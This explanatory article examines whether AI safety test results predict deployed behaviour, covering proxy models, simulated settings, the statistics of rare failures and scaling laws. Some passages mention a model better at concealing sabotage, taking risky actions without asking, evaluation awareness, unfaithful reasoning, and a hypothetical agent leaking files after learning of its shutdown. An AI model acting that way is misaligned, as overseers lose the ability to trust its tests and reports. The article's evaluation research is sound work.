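# Do AI test results predict behaviour in real use? Small models, simulated settings and the validity of test methods

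## What it means for a test to be valid

A test is valid to the degree that its result supports the conclusions people draw from it. Developers of large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots and coding agents, test each new model and draw conclusions about how it will behave in deployment, when people use it for real tasks inside or outside the company that built it. Many of these tests examine a stand-in: a smaller model, an invented situation, or an explanation of what the model computes. Developers need separate evidence to show whether the stand-in predicts the model's behaviour in deployment.

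Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, is a typical case. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the public document on the model's testing, covers automated audits of thousands of transcripts, tests of the model's capacity for sabotage, and observations from pilot use. Anthropic concluded that the model was well aligned (roughly, that it acts as its developers intend) and that it misbehaved about as rarely as its predecessor. Testers did find more problems in some areas: the model had become better at concealing sabotage, and it sometimes took risky actions without asking when it operated a computer. Anthropic judged that these findings did not affect the decision to release. The company also ran a series of evaluations on Claude Opus 5 before its release in July, which that model's *System Card* (2026) describes.

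A pass implies at least that the model seldom misbehaved in these runs of these tests. A safety researcher would also like to conclude that the model has a stable disposition to behave well, of which the scores are a sign. A customer wants a forecast that the model will seldom misbehave over the coming year, on tasks that no tester wrote. The first claim can be true even if the other two are false. *Claude Opus 4.6*, a LessWrong commentary on the system card, raises this problem for any property X: if a model passed all the tests for X, would that mean it has X?

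### Three substitutions

Researchers study small models in place of large ones mainly because of cost. Training a frontier language model takes tens of thousands of specialised processors. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (König, Pawelczyk and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers working at that scale can train a model only once. An experiment needs at least two training runs, one with the change under study and one without it. So researchers use a proxy model, a smaller or cheaper model studied in place of the one of interest. König and colleagues use the term more narrowly, for a model that follows the original training recipe with far less computing power, such as one with 1 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) in place of one with 90 billion. Outsiders have a further reason to use proxies, because companies routinely withhold even the parameter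 counts of their proprietary models.

Testers use simulated settings instead of real ones largely for safety. Suppose a tester wants to know whether an AI agent with access to a company's email would leak a confidential file after learning that the company plans to shut the agent down. Trying this at a real company could cause a real leak, so the tester invents a company, writes its emails, and gives the agent tools that only appear to send anything. Testers also use simulations because there are no public users to observe before release, and because the worst behaviours may be too rare to wait for. Anthropic supplemented its simulated tests of Opus 4.6 with evidence from internal pilots and from an external pilot whose users had opted in. Pilots are closer to deployment than simulations are, but they cover only part of it.

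The third substitution is an explanation in place of the computation itself. A developer can record every number inside a network, but a person cannot tell from billions of multiplications why the model gave an answer. An outside tester often sees only the output text. Both therefore rely on explanation tools, methods that are supposed to show why a model produced an output or what it represents internally. The simplest is to read the reasoning a model writes before its answer. In testing Opus 4.6, Anthropic also used sparse autoencoders, which are auxiliary networks that split a model's internal activity into features that people can try to label, and attribution graphs, which trace how internal features contribute to an output.

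A single study can make all three substitutions, for example by applying an explanation tool to a small model in a fictional office. Each substitution brings its own assumptions, and König and colleagues warn that threats to validity accumulate when researchers combine such shortcuts.

### Four kinds of validity

König and colleagues take their scheme from Shadish, Cook and Campbell, whose textbook on experimental design is standard in the social sciences. They treat research on large models as a set of causal questions about how a change to the training recipe (the architecture, the data and everything else the developer controls) would alter an outcome such as a benchmark score. In the ideal experiment, researchers train many models with the change and many without it, then take the difference between the average outcomes. Any affordable study estimates that difference indirectly, and it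 can go wrong in four ways. The same four apply, with small adjustments, to a test of a finished model.

Statistical validity concerns whether an estimate from a limited sample is close to the true value. Suppose a tester runs 300 independent simulated conversations and sees no misbehaviour. If the true failure rate in such conversations is p, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)^300, which drops below 5% only when p exceeds about 1%. The tester can therefore rule out failure rates above about 1% with 95% confidence, but not lower ones. On a service with a million similar conversations a day, a 1% rate would mean 10,000 failures daily.

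A study has internal validity if the effect it reports came from the cause it names. Newer families of models need much less computing power to reach a given benchmark score. Improved architectures may be the reason, but over the same years developers also changed their training data, and there is evidence that they increasingly tuned it to resemble benchmark tasks. Comparing published models is not enough to separate these explanations, but an experimenter could do so by training models that differ only in architecture. A similar doubt arises when a company's newest model does better on a safety test than the previous one, because the new safety training is rarely the only thing that changed.

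A finding has external validity if it holds outside the conditions in which researchers obtained it. For example, the learning rate sets how far each training step moves a model's parameters, and its best value usually falls as models grow. A team that tuned it on a small model and used the same value for a large one would therefore set it too high. If the fall follows a regular curve, the team can correct for it. König and colleagues formally state the assumption this requires, and stress that experiments on small models alone can never establish such a regularity, so somebody has to train larger models and check. Some behaviours do not appear at all below a certain size, so small models provide no data from which to extrapolate them.

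Construct validity is whether a test measures the property that its makers say it measures. Researchers who study how much private data a model memorises often fine-tune a finished model (train it further) on the private records for several passes. They usually want to know how much a model memorises when a record appears only once, somewhere in its original training. The results can differ because repetition strengthens memorisation and a model tends to forget what it saw early in training. Even a large, careful fine-tuning experiment on exactly the right model can therefore measure leakage under a different procedure from the one the researchers care about.

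*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of benchmark practice, divides a benchmark into a phenomenon, a task that represents it and a metric that scores the task. In GSM8K, a widely used mathematics benchmark, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is a set of grade-school word problems, and the metric is an exact match with the correct answer. If a model has memorised the problems, it can score well without reasoning, so the task no longer represents the phenomenon. The metric can also fail, by marking a correctly reasoned answer wrong because it is in an unexpected format.

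The substitutions threaten different kinds of validity. A proxy model keeps the original treatment and outcome, so according to König and colleagues it mainly threatens external validity. Using an explanation in place of a computation mainly threatens construct validity, because the tool may not measure what it is supposed to measure. Simulated settings threaten both. The model may act differently in a real office, and a tester who wants to measure its general behaviour may instead measure its behaviour under observation.

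### Constructs and predictions in psychological testing

Construct validity comes from psychology. Between 1950 and 1954, a committee of the American Psychological Association tried to specify what a test's makers should investigate before publishing it. The committee distinguished predictive, concurrent, content and construct validity, the last of which was a new term. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), both members of the committee, explained the reasoning behind it in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*. They addressed traits such as anxiety, for which no single observable outcome shows who has the trait. They insisted that validity belongs to a use of a test and not to the test itself: "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences."

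Their method is to derive many predictions from a theory of the trait and check which ones hold. In one of their examples, test scores correlate with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. The test might measure proneness to anxiety or academic ambition. If it measures ambition, scores should also correlate with social class and career aims; if they don't, that interpretation loses support. A tester can treat an AI safety score in the same way. A low rate of harmful replies might reflect an aversion to harm, a habit of refusing anything unusual, or skill at spotting tests. These explanations predict different responses to harmless but odd requests and to requests that look nothing like a test.

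Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, applies this argument to model capabilities. Researchers cannot measure "mathematical ability" directly, as they can height. They can only collect scores that depend on it, each with some error from, for example, a badly phrased question or a chance disturbance on the day. The simplest model for this is x = Lf + e, where x is the list of observed scores, f the hidden abilities, L a table of how strongly each ability affects each score, and e the error. If two mathematics benchmarks measure the same ability, models that do well on one should do well on the other, and the two sets of scores should agree more closely with each other than with scores on a geography quiz. If they don't agree more closely, the benchmarks may be measuring only a general tendency to score well. Kearns also warns that model size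 affects nearly every score and that an analyst can easily mistake it for an ability, a problem psychologists do not face when testing people.

### Predictive validity and reliability

Predictive validity is how well a test result forecasts a later outcome. Cronbach and Meehl describe a procedure in which the investigator gives the test, later obtains an independent measure of the outcome, and computes the correlation between the two. The test need not resemble the outcome. An employer who doesn't care whether workers can manipulate blocks may still use a block test if its scores forecast job performance. To assess concurrent validity, the investigator takes both measurements at about the same time. A school might do this to find out whether a multiple-choice spelling test can replace dictation.

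For an AI safety test, the equivalent would be to record results before release, measure the same behaviours in deployment by another method, and compare the two. However, the later measurement may be no better than the test. A monitoring system that misses subtle deception will appear to confirm a test that also missed it. Kearns also notes that companies may release only the models that do well in internal testing. If so, nobody learns how the failing models would have behaved, and without that comparison group it is hard to assess the test's predictions.

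A test's accuracy in one area is little evidence of another test's accuracy in a different area. Cronbach and Meehl discuss a vocational interest questionnaire whose engineering scale, given to college students, predicted who would be working as an engineer 19 years later. They count this as only weak support for the questionnaire's other scales, since interest in engineering might settle early while interest in art or social work was still changing. By the same reasoning, a company whose tests correctly predicted how often its model gives bad medical advice has little evidence that its sabotage tests are accurate.

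A test can predict behaviour well without having construct validity, for reasons that nobody understands. That is enough while conditions stay the same, but not when people put the system to new uses for which no past correlation exists. Cronbach and Meehl made this point about counsellors, who must often forecast how a client will act in a situation that no study has covered, and so must rely on some understanding of the underlying trait.

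Reliability is a weaker property than any of these. A reliable test gives about the same result when someone repeats it under the same conditions, but that result can be wrong every time. If the answer key contains a mistake, every repetition will mark the correct answer wrong, and the average score will still look stable. Agreement between graders can mislead in the same way. *Construct Validity of Claude Opus 4.8's System Card*, another LessWrong post, objects that the AI graders in that card come largely from the same model family as the system under test, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. Reliability still matters, because scores that vary widely at random cannot predict anything well.

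### Evaluation awareness, model organisms and faithfulness

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested, whether or not its behaviour changes as a result. In psychology, Cronbach and Meehl discuss a similar problem with human subjects. They mention experiments in which people took the same test with instructions either to tell the truth or to look good to an employer, and they treat a large shift in scores as a limit on what the test can reveal about typical behaviour. A language model may recognise a test without saying so. Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 describes the model's evaluation awareness as "not always verbalized". *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated*, a critical LessWrong post about Opus 4.6, reports that the outside evaluator Apollo Research could not produce meaningful results on that model because it was too aware of being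 tested.

A model organism is a model that researchers deliberately train to show a known behaviour, such as pursuing a hidden goal, so that they can study the behaviour or try out tools for finding it. The name comes from biology, where fruit flies and mice serve a similar purpose. Because the researchers planted the behaviour, they have a ground truth, or known correct answer, for scoring a tool. However, the planted behaviour is another stand-in, in this case for behaviour that arises by itself in ordinary training, and it may be easier to find.

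Faithfulness is how closely an explanation matches what the model computes, regardless of how convincing it looks. For example, a model might take an answer from a hint in the question and then write a derivation that never mentions the hint. The explanation is unfaithful even if every line is correct mathematics, and a reader who checks only whether the steps make sense would accept it.

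## What theory says can be inferred from a test

To forecast behaviour in deployment from a test result, a developer has to assume that something stays the same between the test and deployment. Researchers can write the main assumptions as equations and work out, mostly with elementary mathematics, how wrong a forecast will be when one of them is false.

### From a small model to a large one

König and colleagues write the training recipe as ψ, a change to it as a (say, adding 10,000 examples of refusals to the training data) and the outcome as y (say, the share of harmful requests that the model complies with). They define the effect of the change as

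τ(a, y; ψ) = E[y(a) | ψ] − E[y(∅) | ψ],

where y(a) is the outcome with the change, y(∅) is the outcome without it, and E is an average over the random variation between training runs. If models trained on the original recipe comply with 9% of harmful requests on average, and models trained with the extra refusals comply with 5%, then τ is −4 percentage points. The effect belongs to one recipe. The same 10,000 examples might do more or less for a model with different training data or ten times as many parameters.

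A team that can test only small models measures the effect for a scaled-down recipe, ψ′. Its result applies exactly to the large model if τ(a, y; ψ) = τ(a, y; ψ′). This means the change must shift both models' compliance rates by the same number of percentage points, though the rates themselves can differ. That is a strong assumption. If the large model complies with only 3% of harmful requests before the change, a fall of 4 points is impossible. The team might instead assume that the change removes the same proportion of failures at every size, which would predict a fall from 3% to about 1.7%. The team can't tell which assumption is right from an experiment at a single size.

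Experiments at several model sizes can rule out some hypotheses about how an effect changes with size, but only within the range tested. Suppose the effect is −4 points at 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, and the developer plans to train a model with 90 billion. The effect may be −4 points at every size, or it may stay at −4 points up to 20 billion parameters and then fade to zero because larger models learn the added refusals as special cases. Both hypotheses predict the same results for every model the developer has trained, so those results are not evidence for one over the other. More runs at 8 billion parameters would make the estimate at that size more precise but would not help predict the effect at 90 billion.

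The developer may still have good reasons to expect the effect to persist. König and colleagues mention two, both from outside the small-model experiment: a research record showing that similar effects held at larger scales, and a theory that supports the experimental design.

### When the test has a different mix of situations

Now suppose that the tester has the right model but not the right mix of situations. Let q_s be the share of deployment that consists of situation s, and r_s the model's failure rate in that situation. The overall failure rate in deployment is the weighted average

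R = Σ q_s r_s.

A test has its own shares, p_s, so its failure rate is Σ p_s r_s. This can differ greatly from the deployment rate even when the model behaves identically in each situation. For example, a chatbot might fail in 0.01% of ordinary conversations and in 4% of jailbreak attempts, where a user tries to get around the model's safety training. In a test with equal numbers of each, it would fail about 2% of the time. If jailbreak attempts make up 0.5% of deployment, the true rate is 0.995 × 0.01% + 0.005 × 4%, or about 0.03%. The test's failure rate is about 67 times as high.

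The tester can correct this by multiplying each result by q_s/p_s, the situation's share in deployment divided by its share in the test. Here each ordinary conversation gets a weight of 1.99 and each jailbreak attempt a weight of 0.01. A lopsided test can even be better, because it puts more testing effort where failures are common.

The correction works only if r_s is the same in the test and in deployment. r_s will differ if the model recognises the test and behaves better because of it, or if real attackers are more skilled than the tester. Grouping jailbreaks by the attacker's skill would help with the second problem but leave fewer test conversations in each category.

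The tester must also know the deployment shares, and before release usually has to take them from an earlier model. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), an OpenAI study, lists reasons these shares change, including new applications, world events and seasonal patterns of use.

Finally, the test must contain every situation that occurs in deployment. Suppose the developer gives the chatbot a new tool for sending email, and 0.1% of conversations use it. If the old test had no such conversations, their weight would be 0.001/0, which is undefined, and there would be no results to weight. The failure rate in these conversations could be anything from 0% to 100%, so the overall rate could be anything from about 0.03% to 0.13%. That range may be acceptable if all failures are equally bad, but it is much less reassuring if failures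 with email can leak a customer's records while the others produce only rude replies.

A better statistical method would not fill the gap. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) make the general point in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* that if a model's behaviour on common inputs carries little information about its behaviour on rare ones, no forecaster who sees only the common inputs can predict how it will behave on the rare ones. To infer anything about the email conversations, the tester has to create some or assume that they resemble conversations already in the test.

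A failure rate therefore also has no definite meaning until somebody specifies the inputs. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) stress this in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* when discussing automated red teaming, in which a program searches for prompts that make a model fail. The search is a good way to find out how a model can fail. But it moves towards prompts that cause failures as it runs, so the share of its prompts that do so does not show how often users would meet the same failure.

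### Clean results and rare failures

Even with the right model and the right mix, a test may be too small. The earlier bound of about 1% from 300 clean conversations follows from a general rule. If n independent trials produce no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which the chance of that result, (1 − p)^n, is 5%. Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, so the bound is p ≈ 3/n.

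Statisticians call this the rule of three. It is common in medicine, where doctors often judge the risk of a complication that no patient has yet had. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) reviews this literature and notes that the usual normal approximation can fail in such cases. That approximation gives an interval of about two standard errors either side of the estimate. With no events, both the estimate and its standard error are zero, so the interval shrinks to zero and the treatment appears perfectly safe.

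With no failures in 10,000 trials, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.03%, or up to 300 failures a day on a service with a million uses a day. The true number may be zero, but the test can't rule out 100 or 200. Lowering the bound to one failure a day would take about three million trials without a failure. This is an old problem in software engineering. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) cites work by Littlewood and Strigini from 1993 on how many trials it takes to demonstrate a very small failure probability.

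A clean result, meaning a test with no failures, is better evidence about common failures than about rare ones. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, a paper from the security company APIsec, Kaur (2026) examines how well a clean result distinguishes a failure rate from one half as high. With 520 prompts, the size of the public benchmark AdvBench, a clean result is about 14 times as likely if the failure rate is 0.5% as it is if the rate is 1%. It is only 1.3 times as likely at 0.05% as at 0.1%, so 520 clean trials would give a company almost no evidence that it had halved a 0.1% failure rate. Kaur concludes that current benchmarks are large enough for common kinds of harm but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones.

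The rule of three also assumes that the trials are independent. Suppose the 10,000 trials are 100 prompts run 100 times each. If the prompt entirely determines whether the model fails, the tester has only 100 independent observations, and the bound is 3% instead of 0.03%. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examines how developers report results with few or no failures, and finds that one OpenAI result comes from repeated attempts at a single task. It also warns that a reported 0% with no denominator may not mean zero failures. Four failures in 1,000 trials round to 0%, but that rate would produce 4,000 failures a day on the service above.

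The bound also depends on the grader. If a grader catches only half of all failures, a test in which it finds no failures limits only the rate of failures it would catch. The bound on all failures is then twice as high, or 6/n.

Williams and colleagues give an example at a larger scale: a catastrophic failure that occurs once in every 10 million conversations, and a test of one million. The chance that the test contains at least one such failure is

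1 − (1 − 1/10,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 1 − e^(−0.1) ≈ 9.5%.

A test of a million conversations has about a 90% chance of missing a failure that occurs once in every 10 million. On a service with a million conversations a day, users would meet that failure every ten days on average. The rule of three would still be correct, because a million conversations without a failure rule out only rates above about 3 in a million, which is 30 times the true rate. To have a 95% chance of seeing the failure at least once, the tester would need about 30 million conversations.

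### Making rare failures more common

Importance sampling can reduce the number of trials needed. The tester deliberately makes failures more common, then corrects for this with the same reweighting as before, which works on a model's outputs as well as its inputs. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes a method that alters a model's internal activity to create an unsafe version of it. The researchers sample responses from the unsafe version and weight each one by how much less (or more) likely the original model was to produce it. With 500 samples, they could estimate harmful-output probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. At that rate, only about one in twenty batches of 500 responses from the original model would contain a harmful one.

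This estimate is for a single query, so the tester still needs a realistic mix of queries. Schwarzer and Niekum add that deliberately causing many severe failures may be dangerous, even during a test.

Eshra and colleagues estimate the probability of a rare event in stages. Suppose one prompt in ten produces a long response, one in ten of those produces a very long response, and one in ten of those produces an extremely long one. The probability of an extremely long response is then 1 in 1,000, but the tester only has to estimate probabilities of 1 in 10. They use the method to measure runaway length and repetition on prompts they generate from random numbers. They caution that the probabilities are useful for comparing models under fixed conditions and are not estimates of how often the behaviour occurs in deployment.

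### Extrapolating from near misses

A tester can also look at how close the model came to failing. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), a study mainly from Anthropic, measures this with the "elicitation probability" of a query, which is the probability that a response to that query shows the unwanted behaviour. A simple count of failures discards this information. A thousand queries might all produce harmless responses, yet some may have had a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing a harmful one and others a 1 in a billion chance.

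They convert each elicitation probability p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises as p rises. Let S(ψ) be the fraction of queries with a higher score. They assume that among the riskiest queries

log S(ψ) = aψ + b,

which is a straight line. They fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test and extend the line to scores that only one query in 100,000, say, would exceed.

The assumption is that −log p, where p is the riskiest query's probability of producing the behaviour, shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. Suppose a tester tries 1,000 queries and fits a line to the results. On that line, −log p (using natural logarithms) is 12 for the riskiest query in a hundred and 9 for the riskiest in a thousand, or probabilities of about 6 in a million and 1 in 8,000. The factor is 0.75, so the forecast is 6.75 for the riskiest query in 10,000 and about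 5.1 for the riskiest in 100,000, a probability of roughly 0.6%. The tester can predict that a deployment of 100,000 queries will contain one that produces the behaviour about once in every 160 attempts, although none of the 1,000 test queries came close to that rate.

Small changes in the fitted line can change the forecast substantially. If the value for the riskiest query in a thousand had been 10 instead of 9, the forecast for the riskiest in 100,000 would have been about 0.1%, less than a sixth of the original forecast. The line is fitted to only ten scores, and Jones and colleagues acknowledge that the result can vary from one test set to another.

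Schwarzer and Niekum identify two assumptions behind the method. One is that the line stays straight out to the scale of deployment. Jones and colleagues motivate this with extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that describes the largest values in big samples. Under fairly general conditions, the distribution of the maximum of many random values tends towards one of three types, and one of them, the Gumbel distribution, has a straight tail when plotted this way. But the theory does not guarantee that a given model's scores belong to the Gumbel type, or that a test of 1,000 queries reaches far enough into the tail for the approximation to hold. If high scores become rare more slowly than the line implies, the forecast will be too low.

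The other assumption is that the test includes the kinds of query that will be riskiest in deployment. Schwarzer and Niekum built an experiment in which this assumption usually fails. They gave a small model a secret password and tried to extract it with ordinary jailbreak prompts, plus a few prompts that an algorithm had optimised against that model. The optimised prompts made up 0.32% of the total, so a test set of 44 prompts had about an 87% chance of containing none, while a deployment set of 891 had about a 94% chance of containing at least one. A line fitted to the 44 test scores therefore usually describes only ordinary jailbreaks, however close the fit. The same error can occur with real user prompts. On a set marked as toxic, the forecasts were too low for all eleven models they tested.

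Jones and colleagues also assume that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution, and they checked their forecasts only up to about a thousand times the size of the test. Extrapolation therefore reduces the number of trials a tester needs, but it does not account for situations the test leaves out.

### Ranking and calibration

Many decisions do not require an accurate failure rate. A test ranks models correctly if the models that do better in the test also do better in deployment. It is calibrated if the failure rates in the test match those in deployment. In this invented example, a test ranks four models correctly but understates every failure rate tenfold. The last two columns assume a million uses a day.

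| Model | Rate in test | Rate in deployment | Predicted failures a day | Actual failures a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.005% | 0.05% | 50 | 500 |
| B | 0.02% | 0.2% | 200 | 2,000 |
| C | 0.05% | 0.5% | 500 | 5,000 |
| D | 0.2% | 2% | 2,000 | 20,000 |

This test is good enough for choosing the safest of the four models. If B is an earlier version of A, from before its final round of training, the test also correctly shows that the training helped. But if the company releases only models that fail in less than 0.1% of uses, A, B and C qualify according to the test, but only A actually does. If the company hired enough staff to review the 200 failures a day that the test predicts for model B, they would have 2,000 to review. Any decision that weighs the harm from failures against a fixed cost, such as the price of a monitoring system, also needs accurate failure rates.

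If the company knew that the test always underestimated by a factor of ten, it could calibrate the test by multiplying the results by ten. But it could learn this only by comparing earlier tests with earlier deployments, and it would have to assume that the same factor holds for the next model.

Williams and colleagues score "directional accuracy" (whether a forecast correctly says that a behaviour will become more or less common after a new release) separately from "rate calibration". They regard calibration as the more ambitious goal, since a well-calibrated forecast would also get the direction right. That holds only when the errors are smaller than the differences between models. A test whose estimates are all within a factor of two of the truth is fairly well calibrated, but it can easily put two models in the wrong order when their true rates differ by 20%.

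Ranking is the weaker requirement, but it also depends on the mix of situations. The earlier chatbot fails in 0.01% of ordinary conversations and 4% of jailbreak attempts. A rival might fail in 0.05% of ordinary conversations and 1% of jailbreak attempts. In a test with equal numbers of each, the rival looks much safer, with a failure rate of about 0.5% against 2%. In deployment, where only 0.5% of conversations are jailbreak attempts, the rival fails in about 0.055% of conversations and the first chatbot in about 0.03%. A company that chose between them on the unweighted test would pick the one that fails more often in deployment.

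## Training experiments: do results on small models hold for large ones?

Researchers can check whether an effect carries over from small models to large ones by training both. Several groups have done this for capabilities and training choices, with hundreds of models or more. The "large" models in these experiments usually have about a billion parameters or fewer, because few groups can afford to train bigger ones repeatedly.

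### Scaling laws

A scaling law is an equation that predicts an outcome of training from the size of the model and the amount of data. The usual outcome is the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. At each token (a word or piece of a word), the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss is the average of −log q, where q is the probability it assigned to the token that actually came next. A common form of the law is

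L(p, d) = ε + A/p^α + B/d^β,

where p is the number of parameters and d the number of training tokens. The constant ε is the irreducible loss, which remains however large the model and the data set become. The second term is the extra loss from having too few parameters, and the third is the extra loss from having too little data. Researchers train small models of several sizes on various amounts of data, find the values of ε, A, α, B and β that best match the measured losses, and then insert the p and d of the large model they plan to train.

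Suppose data is so plentiful that the third term is negligible, and models with 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion parameters reach losses of 2.6, 2.2 and 2.0. The improvement halves with each tenfold increase in size, from 0.4 to 0.2. The law therefore predicts a further improvement of 0.1 at 10 billion parameters, to a loss of 1.9. If the improvements keep halving, the loss approaches 1.8, which is the value of ε.

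Forecasts of this kind can be accurate even for much larger models. König and colleagues cite a team that accurately predicted the performance of a 67-billion-parameter model from models trained with a thousandth of the computing power. But the two most influential studies of scaling laws contradict each other, as *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) recounts. Kaplan and colleagues concluded in 2020 that developers with more computing power should increase parameters much faster than data, and developers who followed this advice trained their models on too little text. Hoffmann and colleagues found in 2022 that the two should grow at the same rate. Later researchers traced the disagreement to details of method that distort results mainly in small models, including how carefully each team had tuned the training settings at each size.

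### Tuning the small models

Developers choose these settings, called hyperparameters, before training. One example is the learning rate. Lourie and colleagues tested how much the search for good hyperparameters affects a scaling law. They fitted laws to models with 4 to 34 million parameters, checked them on models with 67 to 134 million, and kept models with 268 million for a final test. When they tried 4 combinations of hyperparameters per model size, they could see no law. With 16, the results were still too noisy to fit reliably, and with 64, a law was visible but extrapolated poorly. They got an accurate law only with 256 combinations per size.

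Most other choices mattered less. For instance, the researchers counted parameters in six ways, and each gave a reasonable scaling law. Lowering the learning rate over the course of training cut the squared error on the final test by 98%, but a scaling law was recognisable even without it.

Small models need a longer search because fewer combinations work well for them. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of randomly chosen combinations came within 0.1 bits per character of the best achievable loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. A team that tries four combinations at random therefore has about a 28% chance of finding a good one for the smaller model and a 73% chance for the larger. Its small models will tend to look worse than they should, by an amount that varies from size to size.

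Suppose that poor tuning in the earlier example raised the measured loss of the 100-million-parameter model from 2.2 to 2.25. The improvements would then be 0.35 and 0.25, and the forecast for 10 billion parameters would be 1.82 instead of 1.9. The estimate of ε would fall from 1.8 to about 1.4.

A thorough search is feasible at these sizes. The computing power needed for a training run is proportional to parameters times data, so if both grow at the same rate, it rises with the square of the model's size. Lourie and colleagues calculate that one run at 1 billion parameters takes as much computing power as 65,536 runs at 4 million.

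Even well-tuned small models have limits as predictors of large ones. When the researchers fitted the law to several independent samples of runs, the curves agreed near the data but gave very different values of ε. The other two terms shrink as models and data sets grow, so someone who extrapolates two laws far enough to see which design is better ends up mostly comparing two poorly estimated values of ε.

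Lourie and colleagues ran into this problem when they compared two versions of the transformer, the standard architecture for language models. Its normalisation layers, which keep internal values in a stable range, can come before or after each main block of computation. Placing them before gave better results at the sizes tested, but the forecast for larger models depended on an assumption. The "after" version eventually performs better if each design has its own ε, but not if they share the same one. The researchers chose "before", partly because the "after" version was harder to tune. The field had already reached the same answer after nearly three years of work. The researchers knew this in advance, so the case is weaker evidence for their method than a correct forecast on an open question would be.

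A curve that closely fits results from small models can also lead to a bad decision over a much smaller increase in model size. *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining* (2026) concerns how many times to repeat a limited data set. A curve fitted at 35 million parameters predicted that as much repetition as possible would be best, which meant a count of 48 at 50 million parameters, but a count of 32 gave a lower loss. In the three conditions with the closest fits, the curve's typical error was below 0.0064, yet choosing the count it predicted to be best raised the loss by 0.032 to 0.035. The experiment tested only one simple type of curve, so a method that models how the best count changes with model size might do better.

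### From loss to abilities

Loss is easier to predict than performance on a task. It depends on the probabilities the model assigns to a huge number of tokens, so a slight improvement lowers it slightly. A benchmark usually counts only correct answers. Suppose a problem takes ten steps and the model must get all of them right. With a 50% chance of getting each step right, it solves 0.1% of problems. At 80% it solves 11%, and at 95% it solves 60%. A researcher who had tested only models at the 50% level would see scores close to zero and have almost nothing to extrapolate from.

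Many researchers predict a large model's loss first and then convert it into a benchmark score. This works only if scores change predictably with loss. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement in 18, or 39%. On the other tasks, scores fell as the loss improved, changed direction, jumped suddenly, varied too much to fit a curve, or showed no trend.

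The 39% comes from one collection of models, so it is not a general success rate. The same paper shows that whether results follow a regular trend can depend on the set-up. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, one group's models improved regularly while another's did not, and the two groups had used different numbers of answer choices. On the reading test BoolQ, one group's results appeared to have no trend only because its models covered too narrow a range of losses.

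Loss and ability are more closely related when all the models learn from the same data. Lourie and colleagues rely on evidence that such models have similar abilities at the same loss, even if they differ in size or architecture. This no longer holds when the data changes, so they recommend their method only for improving the model, not for choosing its data. Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, compared 18 reasoning models from six families, which differed in their training data among other things. Ranking the models by loss on ordinary web text gave an average rank correlation with their benchmark scores of only 0.36, where 1 would mean the same order. A measure based on how well each model predicted the steps of worked solutions reached 0.81.

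Some abilities seem absent in models below a threshold size and then appear quickly, which researchers call emergence. Whether such an ability looks absent in small models depends partly on the metric. In the ten-step example, the solution rate stays near zero while the probability of each correct step rises steadily, so measuring that probability would reveal progress much earlier. But Lourie, Hu and Cho cite cases in which the jump persists under other metrics.

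### Choosing training data

A developer who wants to choose between data sets needs only to know which will produce the better large model. Decision accuracy measures how often small models give the right answer. It is the share of pairwise choices on which small and large models agree. This invented example has four data recipes, each a particular selection of sources and filters:

| Recipe | Small model's score | Large model's score |
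|---|---|---|
| A | 52% | 68% |
| B | 47% | 63% |
| C | 45% | 65% |
| D | 40% | 59% |

Four recipes make six pairs: AB, AC, AD, BC, BD and CD. The small-model results predict the wrong winner only for BC, so decision accuracy is 5/6, or 83%. Random guessing would give 50% on average. The measure counts every pair equally, whether or not a mistake changes which recipe the developer chooses. Here the developer would correctly choose A. If the results had reversed A and B instead of B and C, decision accuracy would still be 83%, but the developer would have chosen the wrong recipe.

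*DataDecide* (Magnusson, Tai and colleagues, 2025), a study led by the Allen Institute for AI, trained 1,050 models to measure how well results on small models hold for larger ones. It used 25 recipes, 14 sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, and three random seeds (which set the starting parameters and the order of the data). The study ranked the recipes by the average score of 150-million-parameter models on ten benchmarks. For about 80% of the 300 pairs of recipes, the better one in this ranking was also better at 1 billion parameters; for the other 60 or so, it was not. Some of these were probably near ties, because the standard deviation of scores between seeds was as high as 2 percentage points at 1 billion parameters.

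Magnusson and colleagues also tried eight ways of fitting scaling laws to results from models of several sizes. None led to better decisions than ranking the recipes at one size with the same computing power. A scaling law can predict that one recipe will overtake another as models grow, but this requires estimating a curve for each recipe, and errors in those curves can cancel out the advantage.

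Accuracy differed greatly between benchmarks. Very small models were enough to rank recipes on ARC Easy, a set of simple science questions, while on BoolQ even fairly large ones did little better than chance. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) investigated why in *Signal and Noise*. They define a benchmark's signal as the difference between the highest and lowest scores in a group of models, divided by the mean score. Noise is the standard deviation of one model's scores across the last few versions saved during training, also divided by the mean. If scores range from 40% to 50% with a mean of 45%, and one model's score fluctuates with a standard deviation of 0.9 points, the signal is 0.22, the noise is 0.02, and their ratio is about 11.

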